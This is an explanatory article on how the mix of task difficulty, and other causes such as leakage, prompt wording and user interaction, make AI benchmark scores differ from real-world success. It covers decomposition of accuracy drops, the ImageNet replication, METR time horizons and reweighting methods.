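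Users may attempt harder tasks when a model improves. *More than Marketing?* cites research on interactive systems in which people changed their behaviour in response to the system's performance, which made the effects of the two hard to separate. Suppose a new version of the example model gets 70% of hard tasks right instead of 55%, with the same accuracy on easy tasks, and users respond by raising the share of hard tasks they give it from 20% to 50%. The overall success rate would fall from 87% to 82.5%, even though the new version is better.

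### How long real tasks are

Usage data can show which tasks people bring to a product, but only for those who already use it. Appel and colleagues sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai and a million records from the API, all from one week in November 2025. They had Claude estimate how long each task would take a skilled person working alone and judge whether the task had succeeded.

| | Claude.ai | API |
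|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Success rate | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at which success falls to 50% | about 19 hours | 3.5 hours |

API tasks were shorter than Claude.ai tasks but had a lower success rate, so task length isn't the only thing that affects success. Each API record is a single prompt and reply, whereas a Claude.ai user can correct mistakes over many turns. Within the API data, success fell with length, from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for those over five hours.

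Appel and colleagues got the 19-hour figure by extending a straight line based on averages for types of work, such as correcting software errors. Each average combines short and long conversations, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude could do half of all 19-hour jobs. On METR's fixed set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same period, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours. Users choose which tasks to give Claude and help it along the way, and both could widen the gap between the two figures.

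Part of the gap may also come from how METR times its tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR pays people a bonus for speed and counts only successful attempts, so its task lengths tend to be shorter than the time a typical person would need. A task that METR lists as 2 hours might therefore count as a longer task in the usage data.

The usage figures are also imperfect, because Claude judged its own success and Anthropic compared such judgments with a human researcher's on only a small set of conversations. Appel and colleagues describe the measures as directionally accurate, not exact. A few very long tasks may also raise the average far above the typical task. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from paid work, the average task takes a person 8.6 hours, but the median is 4 hours and the longest is 605.

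The average GDPval task takes nearly three times as long as the average task on Claude.ai. The two sets of times come from different methods, but a gap that large suggests that GDPval tasks tend to be longer than those in ordinary chat. A GDPval score could easily understate how often chat users succeed, though it may be more relevant to a firm that delegates whole assignments.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 before its next set of data, from February 2026, so that data offers a test of whether users bring harder tasks to better models. The average task on Claude.ai became slightly simpler. The estimated time a person would need fell by about two minutes, and the education needed to understand the prompts fell from 12.2 years to 11.9. Anthropic's March report links the change partly to more casual users, as personal conversations rose from 35% of the total to 42%. Coding work was also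 moving from Claude.ai to the API, where the agent Claude Code divides a job into smaller requests that count as separate tasks. Existing users may well have become more ambitious, but the averages can't show whether they did because the mix of users and tasks also changed.

People who had used Claude for longer brought more demanding tasks. For each additional year since they signed up, their prompts required almost one more year of schooling to understand. Those who had joined at least six months earlier also had a success rate about 5 points higher, or 3 points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same kind of task. They may have learned to use the model better. But early users may also have differed from the start, and people who got poor results may have left before Anthropic collected the data.

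These figures go out of date quickly. By June, Anthropic (2026) reported that sessions increasingly consisted of long-running tasks in which Claude acts as an agent. A typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in Anthropic's chat and office products, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Chat data from November 2025 is therefore not a sound basis for a target mix for agents in late 2026.

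### The inspection paradox

Users often select tasks that are easier for the model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. Gans compares what a model knows to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model can answer correctly, and the planks between them sag more over longer spans.

Suppose the spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is

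**0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres**

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A random point on the bridge is more likely to be on a long span because long spans take up more of the bridge. A walker who can accept an average of up to 6 metres would wrongly conclude from the engineer's figure that the bridge is safe.

The size of the effect depends on how uneven the spans are:

**Walker's average = engineer's average × (1 + (standard deviation ÷ engineer's average)²)**

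The spans in the example have a standard deviation of 3 metres, so the walker's average is 5 × (1 + 0.36) = 6.8 metres. In Gans's main model, the pylons stand at random points, so the standard deviation equals the engineer's average and the walker's average is twice the engineer's. The AI model's average error on a span is proportional to the span's length, so users experience twice the error that the engineer's method would predict. Doubling the number of pylons, which represents a more capable AI model, can shorten the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The two averages then fall to 2.5 and 3.4 metres, but their ratio stays the same.

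Gans makes several simplifying assumptions. Tasks lie along a line, and users' tasks are spread evenly along it. The places where the AI model has knowledge are random, and the user cannot tell which places those are. The benchmark gives every span of the line the same weight, whatever its length.

Gans's result depends heavily on the last assumption. A benchmark that sampled tasks evenly along the bridge would also give 6.8 metres, and one that kept only tasks that models fail would probably exaggerate the weak spots. Knowledge and tasks are also probably related. Developers train models on what people write, and people probably write more about common tasks than rare ones, so users may be on short spans more often than Gans assumes. He shows mathematically how benchmarks could mislead, but he does not measure how much any real benchmark does.

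Users who choose their tasks can avoid the paradox. If they can see the pylons and cross only the short spans, their average is 2 metres. Even partial knowledge helps. In the example, 80 of every 100 tasks fall on long spans. A user who avoids three-quarters of those is left with 20 tasks on long spans and 20 on short ones, which average 5 metres, the same as the engineer's figure. A more selective user does better. But Gans shows that learning where a model is reliable can be slow when tasks vary in many ways. And a company that hands over a whole process, with no one deciding which cases to hold back, can't avoid the paradox this way.

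### What health benchmarks contain

Labelling a benchmark's items is a more direct way to find out how it differs from real use. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple (2026) did this for 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks. GPT-5.2 labelled most of them by topic, purpose, the patient's age group and other features, while a simple program labelled those based on wearable-device data. Two physicians reviewed the labels for 80 sampled questions and found 97% of them reasonable.

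The team found four blind spots. One was in who the patients are: only 6.4% of the questions concerned children and 4.6% people over 65. Malaria and tuberculosis appeared in 39 and 25 questions respectively. Another was in long-term and preventive care, which Rajkomar and colleagues compared with the reasons for visits to doctors' offices in the United States:

| Purpose | Share of benchmark questions | Share of US office visits |
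|---|---|---|
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |

Medical documents were also scarce. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions and text copied from medical records in 0.6%, although patients increasingly ask chatbots to explain both. Finally, few questions involved mental health crises. Only 73 involved suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those came from a single benchmark of forum posts. Nine came from the group of benchmarks that includes simulated conversations with a chatbot. Even if a model handled all nine well, its true failure rate on such cases could plausibly be as high as 28%.

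Rajkomar and colleagues call the benchmark distribution "effectively inverted" relative to primary care, but this overstates the difference because the share of new symptoms is almost identical in the two. It is also doubtful that a chatbot benchmark should match the mix of office visits, since someone with diabetes may see a doctor about their medication and ask a chatbot about a rash. The age figures are uncertain too, because the labels depend on what users mention, and an older person who doesn't give their age may well be labeled as an ordinary adult.

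The audit covers the content of the questions and states that it did not test whether models do worse on the missing kinds. Whether the gaps distort a score depends on that. If a model were 20 points less accurate on questions about chronic disease than on the rest, raising their share from 5.5% to 39% would lower its overall accuracy by 6.7 points.

### Test questions from a live service

Evaluators can avoid some of the selection by authors by taking test items from a service in use. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) drew its final test set of 620 questions from more than seven million that US physicians asked OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical AI tool, during one week in June 2026.

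Those 620 questions do not preserve the natural mix. Feng and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, regardless of how many came from each specialty, and took half from questions that included information about a patient. They left out follow-up questions, questions in other languages, and tasks such as translation or summarising. A language model lightly rewrote the questions to protect privacy, and only those that a physician later rated stayed in the set. Equal sampling helps cover many fields, but because of it, an average over the 620 questions does not estimate performance across the seven million.

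Feng and colleagues caution that clinicians may send certain kinds of questions to a specialised tool, so the mix of questions it receives could differ from the mix in an independently built test set. For example, a physician might ask OpenEvidence about a drug interaction and use a general chatbot to draft a letter.

Physicians compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of three general-purpose models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without knowing which system had written each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. On 187 questions from HealthBench, one of the six benchmarks in the Apple audit, the margin was 14.1 points. An earlier study, using questions from an organisation's ChatGPT service, found that general-purpose models did better than specialised tools, including OpenEvidence.

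Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may use the two services for different purposes. If so, each tool might do best on the questions its own users bring, and the ranking would depend on whose questions an evaluator picked. But other differences between the studies could also have contributed to the disagreement. In the earlier study, 12 physicians scored answers one at a time, whereas Feng and colleagues had 149 physicians compare them in pairs. OpenEvidence also collected the questions and ran the survey for the newer study.

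## Measured cases, and how to tell a change of mix from other causes

When a system does worse in use than on a benchmark, the real tasks may be harder, or the system may be less accurate on tasks of the same difficulty. Often both are true. If the mix of difficulty is the cause, the benchmark's accuracy at each level of difficulty still holds, and a user only has to weight those accuracies by the share of real tasks at each level. If accuracy has fallen at the same difficulty, someone has to measure it again.

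### Splitting a drop into two parts

The model in the running example gets 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones right, which gives 87% on a benchmark with 80% easy items. Suppose a company tries it on a sample of its own tasks, of which 40% are easy. The model succeeds on 92% of the easy tasks and 47% of the hard ones, or 65% overall. To find out how much of the 22-point drop comes from the mix, the company can change one thing at a time:

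| Accuracy on easy and hard tasks | Benchmark's mix (80% easy) | Company's mix (40% easy) |
|---|---|---|
| As on the benchmark: 95% and 55% | 87% | 71% |
| As in the company: 92% and 47% | 83% | 65% |

If the company changes the mix first, overall accuracy goes from 87% to 71% and then to 65%, so 16 points come from the mix and 6 from lower accuracy at the same difficulty. If it changes the accuracy figures first, overall accuracy goes from 87% to 83% and then to 65%, so 18 points come from the mix and 4 from lower accuracy.

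The order matters because the model lost more accuracy on hard tasks (8 points) than on easy ones (3 points), which widened the gap between them from 40 points to 45. Turning 40% of the tasks from easy into hard lowers overall accuracy by 0.40 × 40 = 16 points with the old gap and 0.40 × 45 = 18 with the new one. The extra 2 points arise only because the mix and the gap both changed, so neither order is more correct. An evaluator can report both results or average them, which attributes 17 points to the change of mix and 5 to the model's lower accuracy within each difficulty level.

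The ambiguity is small here but can be large. If the model had kept its 95% on easy tasks and fallen to 15% on hard ones, its overall accuracy in the company would be 47%. The mix would account for either 16 or 32 of the 40 points lost.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a formal version. They developed it for programs that make predictions from data, but it works with any label attached to the cases, including a difficulty level. They compare the two sets of accuracy figures on a third mix, the "shared distribution", which favours the kinds of case that are common in both places. Each level gets a weight proportional to

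**(benchmark share × company share) ÷ (benchmark share + company share)**

In the example, this is 0.32 ÷ 1.2 = 0.267 for easy tasks and 0.12 ÷ 0.8 = 0.15 for hard ones. Scaled to add up to 100%, the shared mix is 64% easy and 36% hard. The drop then has three parts:

| Accuracy figures | Mix | Overall accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 87.0% | |
| Benchmark | Shared | 80.6% | 6.4 points (mix) |
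| Company | Shared | 75.8% | 4.8 points (accuracy) |
| Company | Company | 65.0% | 10.8 points (mix) |

The mix accounts for 17.2 points in total, between the results from the two simple orders. Cai and colleagues warn that the split between the two mix terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so adding them together is safer.

The shared mix is most useful when the two sets of tasks only partly overlap. If a fifth of the company's tasks were harder than anything in the benchmark, the company could not start by reweighting the benchmark results to match its own mix, because it would have no benchmark accuracy for those tasks. The shared mix gives them zero weight, so the middle comparison is still possible. Failures on them count in the last term, which Cai and colleagues interpret as poor performance on cases that were rare or absent before.

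One of their experiments shows how the split depends on what the data record. They trained a program on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and much of the drop appeared as lower accuracy for people who looked alike in the data. But the researchers had deliberately left out education, and people in Maryland tend to be more educated. A new program trained with education included reached 70% in Maryland, so part of the drop had come from a different mix of people. Similarly, if a difficulty scale leaves out something that makes tasks hard, a change of mix will look like a loss of accuracy at equal difficulty.

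Small samples make the split uncertain even when the drop is clear. With 500 benchmark items and 500 company tasks, the 95% margin of error on the 22-point drop is about 5 points. The margin on the 6-point part is about 7 points, because it depends mostly on the benchmark's 100 hard items. The company could be sure that the model did worse on its tasks, but not that the model was less accurate at a given difficulty. Reducing that margin to 3 points would take about five times as many benchmark items and company tasks.

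### The ImageNet replication

The best-studied case comes from image recognition. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared systems on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave paid online workers nearly the same instructions. Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

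Chance could not explain this, because the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about 1 point. There was also evidence against overfitting to the old test photographs, which developers had used for years to choose designs. Overfitting should have made later models gain less on the new photographs than on the old ones, but each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues note that overfitting could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

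They then looked at how they had selected the photographs. Workers saw a grid of photographs and picked those that showed a named object, such as a throne. The share of workers who pick a photograph is its selection frequency, and photographs that nearly everyone picks tend to be easy to recognise. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled photographs by hand:

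| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of photographs alone moved the average score by 14 points. The source, labels and models were the same in all three rows, so this is strong evidence that the mix matters. It does not explain why the first set was not as easy as ImageNet. The original photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the two sets should have been about equally easy.

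Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the first set was harder than it looked. Recht and colleagues had shown each photograph to only about ten workers, so the frequencies they measured were imprecise. ImageNet's photographs had already been through a quality filter, while the Flickr pool still contained many poor ones. A Flickr photograph picked by seven workers out of ten was therefore more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same score to be a mediocre one that scored well by chance. Similarly, if someone tosses 1,000 fair coins ten times each, about one of them will land heads every time and look like a two-headed coin.

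Engstrom and colleagues measured the selection frequencies again with 40 workers per photograph and found averages of 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. Reweighting the new photographs to match the original frequencies shrank the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even with 40 workers, the measurements contain some noise. A statistical model that allowed for it reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, and another method gave 4.6. Selection therefore explains about 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The rest could come from overfitting or from differences that selection frequency doesn't capture.

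The reanalysis also shows that measuring difficulty imprecisely makes the effect of the mix look smaller. Without the correction for noise, the reanalysis would have attributed 6.0 points of the drop to the mix instead of 8.1. Errors group photographs of different difficulty together, so reweighting removes too little of the drop, and the remainder looks like lower accuracy at equal difficulty. Consistent with this explanation, the drop grew from 12 points to 14 when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the original selection with five workers per photograph instead of ten.

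The pattern across models also fits a shift in difficulty. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which the difficulty of photographs follows a bell curve, and a harder test set moves that curve by the same amount for every system. We can check this by converting each accuracy into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The best system fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a shift of 0.36. AlexNet, a much older system, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a shift of 0.31, and the weakest system fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, a shift of 0.32. A single shift of about a third of a standard deviation nearly explains all three drops. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and some other cause that affected every system equally would produce much the same pattern.

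New test images may be harder for models without being harder for people. Recht and colleagues also replicated CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, and model accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. On the images that were hardest for models, people's average accuracy did not differ significantly between the old and new sets. An evaluator who measured difficulty by human error would have seen no change of mix there.

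### AI agents and longer tasks

AI agents succeed much less often on tasks that take a skilled person longer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites METR's results from early 2025, when the best models succeeded on nearly all tasks under about four minutes and on fewer than 10% of those over about four hours. At those rates, a test with 90% short tasks and 10% long ones would have given a score of about 91%, and a test with 10% short tasks and 90% long ones a score of about 19%.

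Those models are now far behind. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 could do about half of software tasks that take a person around 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had often estimated their human times instead of measuring them. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

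Longer tasks are not always harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead:

**Log-odds of success = the system's ability − slope × f(task length)**

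The function f converts human time into difficulty and is the same for every system. It turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds little difficulty, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, adds a lot. The new curves also predicted held-out results better than the old ones.

A test made of 3-minute tasks may therefore be a fairly good guide for a company whose tasks take 20 minutes, provided the tasks are otherwise similar. A forecast based on the straight line would predict a drop that mostly wouldn't happen. If the company did see a large drop, task length would be a poor explanation.

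Nguyen and Fithian also found that giving every system the same slope predicted better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Curves with the same slope never cross, so this finding is another reason to doubt that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was better than Opus 4.5 on short tasks and worse on long ones.

### Does the curve hold outside the test?

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Much real work is messier. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when they were scored on the work as a whole rather than only on passing automatic checks. Both findings suggest that agents succeed less often at a given task length in ordinary work than in the test.

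The November update included more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks require judgment, which isn't measured by how long a person takes to complete them.

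*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. Benchmark-based estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

The ratios are uncertain for two reasons. Naam's benchmark figures are estimates of METR's time horizons, not direct measurements, and are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The human times also may not be comparable. METR times people who are new to a project, while the companies' figures may reflect the speed of their own employees, who know the code and could do the same work faster. The same task would then count as shorter in the companies' figures.

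Errors in METR's timings seem too small to explain most of the gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen the gap. Statistical choices also matter, but a modelling mistake that METR (2026) corrected had changed recent models' 50% horizons by at most 20%.

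Agents are therefore probably less successful in these companies than on METR's tasks of the same length, though the ratio is too rough to use as a correction factor. It is still unclear whether difficulty is the cause, because internal tasks may be harder in ways that their length doesn't show, as with education in the Maryland example. The accuracy curve doesn't hold when difficulty is measured by human time, but it might hold on a scale that also included messiness and the need for judgment.

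### Safety tests and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's system cards report failure rates for deliberately difficult prompts and for ordinary traffic, but don't break down either rate by difficulty. For harassment, GPT-5.5 failed on about 18% of the difficult prompts and about 0.056% of ordinary traffic. These two totals aren't enough to separate the effect of a change of mix from other causes, but they do limit what the mix could be.

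If turns in traffic that are as difficult as those in the test also fail 17.8% of the time, they can make up at most 0.056 ÷ 17.8 = 0.31% of traffic, or about one turn in 320, even if the model never fails on any other turn. OpenAI could check this by rating the difficulty of a random sample of turns. If 2% were as difficult as the test, we would expect a violation rate of at least 0.36%, more than six times the estimated 0.056%. A change of mix could not then explain the whole difference. Either the model would have to do better on difficult turns in traffic than in the test, or the two grading methods would have to differ.

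If the sample showed that only one turn in 10,000 was that difficult, violations on those turns would make up about 0.002% of traffic. Nearly all violations would then come from turns that looked easier than the test, so a safety team that studied only the difficult prompts would miss them.

### Hip scans, where the effect ran the other way

Medical tests usually look more accurate when the people without the disease are healthy than when they have another illness. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, which pooled 12 studies of AI systems that look for osteonecrosis of the femoral head, the death of bone in the hip joint. Eight compared patients with healthy people, and four with people who had other conditions, such as osteoarthritis or tumours.

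| Group of studies | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls with other conditions | 4 | 95% | 96% | 423 |
| Healthy controls | 8 | 89% | 93% | 111 |
| MRI scans | 6 | 95% | 95% | 382 |
| X-rays | 6 | 87% | 94% | 106 |

The AI systems seemed to do better against diseased controls, who should have been harder to tell apart from patients than healthy controls. But all four studies with diseased controls used MRI, while six of the eight with healthy controls used X-rays, which show early bone death less clearly. The top half of the table therefore largely repeats the bottom half. In the statistical analysis by Lu and colleagues, scan type explained 92% of the variation between studies.

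Sensitivity depends only on the results for people who have the disease, so for a given system and cut-off, a different control group cannot change it. Yet it was 6 points higher in the studies with diseased controls, so those studies must have differed in some other way. Most of the gap disappears when the type of scan is the same. The two MRI studies that used healthy controls both had a sensitivity of 94%, compared with 95% for diseased controls.

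Specificity is less clear, at 89% and 94% in those two MRI studies, still below the 96% for diseased controls. Both studies used older machine-learning methods, and two studies are too few to support a conclusion. Lu and colleagues suggest that fractures, tumours and the after-effects of surgery may look less like osteonecrosis than normal bone does. If so, the diseased controls were the easier cases for the AI. A control's illness makes a case hard only if it resembles the target disease on the test used, as colitis did on the CEA blood test.

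The same problem affects the comparison by disease stage. Sensitivity was 93% in studies of early disease and 89% in studies of all stages, although early disease should be harder to detect. Four of the six early-stage studies used MRI, compared with two of the six all-stage studies.

The studies differed in too many ways to test whether harder cases lower accuracy, so these results don't refute that idea. A better design would keep the AI system and the type of scan the same and change only the cases, as the German antibody study did when it left out borderline samples.

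### Other reasons for a drop

Several other causes can lower a success rate without any change in difficulty. In the decomposition, they appear as lower accuracy at the same difficulty level, so explaining that part of a drop requires further investigation.

Test items may have leaked into a model's training data. Suppose the model's true accuracy on hard tasks is 47%, but it has memorised the answers to 15% of the benchmark's hard items. Its measured accuracy on hard items will be 0.85 × 47% + 15% ≈ 55%, the figure in the running example. The model will then seem to get worse in deployment because the benchmark overstated its accuracy. Evaluators can test for leakage by writing new items of the same difficulty, much as Recht and colleagues did with photographs. They need a difficulty scale that isn't based on the results of models with the same leak, because a hard item that every model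 has memorised will look easy.

Unfamiliar subject matter may also lower accuracy. Workado's detector of AI-written text, for example, seems to have suited academic writing, and such a detector may fail on an ordinary blog post. An evaluator can check for this by comparing accuracy across subjects at the same level of difficulty. If accuracy in one subject is low on both easy and hard tasks, but normal in other subjects, the cause is more likely the subject than the mix of difficulty.

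Prompts also differ between a test and real use. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with more than 500 benchmark runs. Agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service that didn't respond, but could fail when the same request was worded differently. A difficulty scale based on human time or task demands would give both wordings the same difficulty, because the task is the same. A company can check for this effect by running its own tasks with the benchmark's style of prompt and the same tools. If most of the drop in accuracy disappears, the change in the mix of difficulty was not the main cause.

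Repeated runs also help. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times and found that agents often succeeded on one run and failed on another run of the same task. They point out that an agent with 70% accuracy may always fail the same tasks or may fail different ones each time. An evaluator who runs each task only once can't tell which is happening. If the same tasks fail every time, the evaluator can look for what they have in common and check whether such tasks are more common in deployment.

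Agents can also fail because of what happened earlier in a session. *Beyond the Leaderboard* describes research in which web agents' success rates could fall from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a long history of other interactions. The agents still had the information they needed, but most failures happened because they lost track of the goal or got stuck repeating the same steps. A benchmark that starts every task in a fresh session would not measure this drop.

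People who use a system may give it poor information or misunderstand its answers. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used any source they liked. When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and some didn't take up a correct suggestion.

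The study used only ten situations, the same ones for models and people, so the mix of cases did not change. The whole 60-point drop came from lower accuracy at the same difficulty. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but the study shows that a drop this large can occur without a change in the mix.

The cause of a drop in accuracy also depends on what counts as the task. If the evaluator rates the medical situation, the difficulty is the same with and without a user. But many of the messages users typed are harder to diagnose because they leave out the key symptom, so if the evaluator rates those instead, part of the drop would be due to the change of mix. Similarly, the web agents' tasks were harder only if the long history counts as part of the task. Either choice is defensible, but the evaluator has to use the same one for the benchmark and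 the deployment.

### What would count against difficulty as the cause

The difficulty explanation makes testable predictions. One is that accuracy at each difficulty level will be the same on the benchmark and on real tasks. If the model in the example got 95% of easy benchmark items right but only 75% of the company's easy tasks, a harder mix could not explain that 20-point drop.

A harder mix should also lower a model's accuracy more when the gap between its scores on easy and hard tasks is larger. When the share of hard tasks rises by 40 percentage points, a model that solves 95% of easy tasks and 55% of hard ones should lose 16 points, while one that solves 90% and 80% should lose only 4. If both lost 16, something else would have to be affecting the second model. A company that tests several models on the same tasks can make this comparison without knowing why a model failed any particular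 task.

A third test is to give the benchmark's difficulty levels the same weights they have in deployment. If the mix is the cause, this reweighting should remove most of the drop. In the ImageNet case, it removed about two-thirds after the correction for noise. If reweighting removes almost nothing and the difficulty ratings are precise, the mix on that scale is not the cause.

All three tests require a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on the failures it is supposed to explain. Suppose the company labels every task the model fails as hard and every task it completes as easy. Accuracy is then 100% on easy tasks and 0% on hard ones, both on the benchmark and at the company, so the decomposition attributes the entire 22-point drop to the mix, whatever its real cause. The company can avoid this by having people rate the tasks before the model attempts them, or by using results from other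 models. The raters should see benchmark items and company tasks together, without knowing which are which. Otherwise they may rate the company's tasks as harder because they have heard that the model does badly on them.

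## Correcting a score for the mix of tasks in use

An evaluator can estimate a system's success rate on users' tasks before it has attempted any of them, using its accuracy at each difficulty level and how common each level is among those tasks. This correction is called reweighting.

### The procedure

Reweighting takes four steps:

1. Label every benchmark item by difficulty, on a scale that also works for users' tasks.
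2. Calculate the system's accuracy at each level.
3. Take a random sample of real tasks and have the same raters label them on the same scale. The share at each level is the estimated target mix.
4. Multiply the accuracy at each level by that level's share of the target mix, and add up the results.

The model in the running example gets 380 of 400 easy items and 55 of 100 hard ones right, so it scores 87%. Suppose a company rates the difficulty of 200 of its own tasks and finds that 120, or 60%, are hard. The corrected estimate is 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 55% = 71%. The company can calculate this without knowing the right answers to its tasks.

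*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) uses similar weights to make it cheaper to test an AI agent that keeps changing. It sorts a benchmark's questions by difficulty, divides them into roughly equal groups and runs only the question closest to the middle of each group. It then weights each result by the group's share of the benchmark to estimate the full benchmark score. If the weights came from a target mix of tasks instead, the same questions would give an estimate of success in use, but a rough one because each question stands for a whole group.

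### Why the corrected score is less precise

Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, gives the standard formula for the variance of such a weighted average. For items that are simply right or wrong, it becomes

**Variance = the sum, over all difficulty levels, of (share in the target mix)² × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of items at that level**

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way.

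| Mix | Weight of a hard item relative to an easy one | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: 20% hard | 1 | 87% | 1.3 points | 84% to 90% |
| Company: 60% hard | 6 | 71% | 3.0 points | 65% to 77% |

The corrected score is less precise because the 100 hard items, a fifth of the benchmark, make up 60% of it. They account for 98% of its variance, so even an unlimited number of extra easy items would leave the standard error at 3.0 points.

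A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 250, so half of the 500 items are in effect wasted. Hait recommends this figure for checking data already collected. An evaluator who knows the target mix in advance can do better by choosing items to suit it. The most precise split gives each level a number of items proportional to its share of the target mix times the standard deviation of its results. In the example, that means 113 easy items and 387 hard ones, for a standard error of 1.7 points. Copying the target mix, with 200 easy and 300 hard items, is nearly as precise, with a standard error of 1.8 points.

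The company's estimate of its own mix is also uncertain. With 200 rated tasks, the share of hard ones has a standard error of 3.5 points. Each point of error in that share changes the corrected score by 0.4 points, so the uncertainty in the mix contributes a standard error of about 1.4 points and raises the total from 3.0 to 3.3.

Signals that are easier to collect than proper grades, such as an AI judge's scores, can restore some of the precision. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) describes a method that works with deployment weights and combines a small set of properly graded items with a larger pool that has only these signals. If the graded items happen to have higher judge scores than the pool, and higher scores correlate with correct answers, the method lowers the estimate to compensate.

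### A test of whether reweighting works

Comparing a corrected score with a measured one shows whether reweighting gives the right answer. *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) makes this comparison on three collections of small images, which show handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10). It tests whether a model's results on a deliberately hard benchmark can predict how it would do on the original, easier mix.

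One study measured each image's difficulty by the average error of a range of models. Its simplest hard benchmark was half ordinary images and half the hardest images from the rest of the same collection. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network on such sets and measured their accuracy on hard test images in five difficulty bands. They then reweighted the results to match the original mix of difficulty, which gave an estimate of accuracy on the original images, and ran the same networks on those images to check it.

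| Images and network | Accuracy on the hard benchmark | Estimate for the original mix | Measured on the original mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional network | 80.2% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simpler network | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
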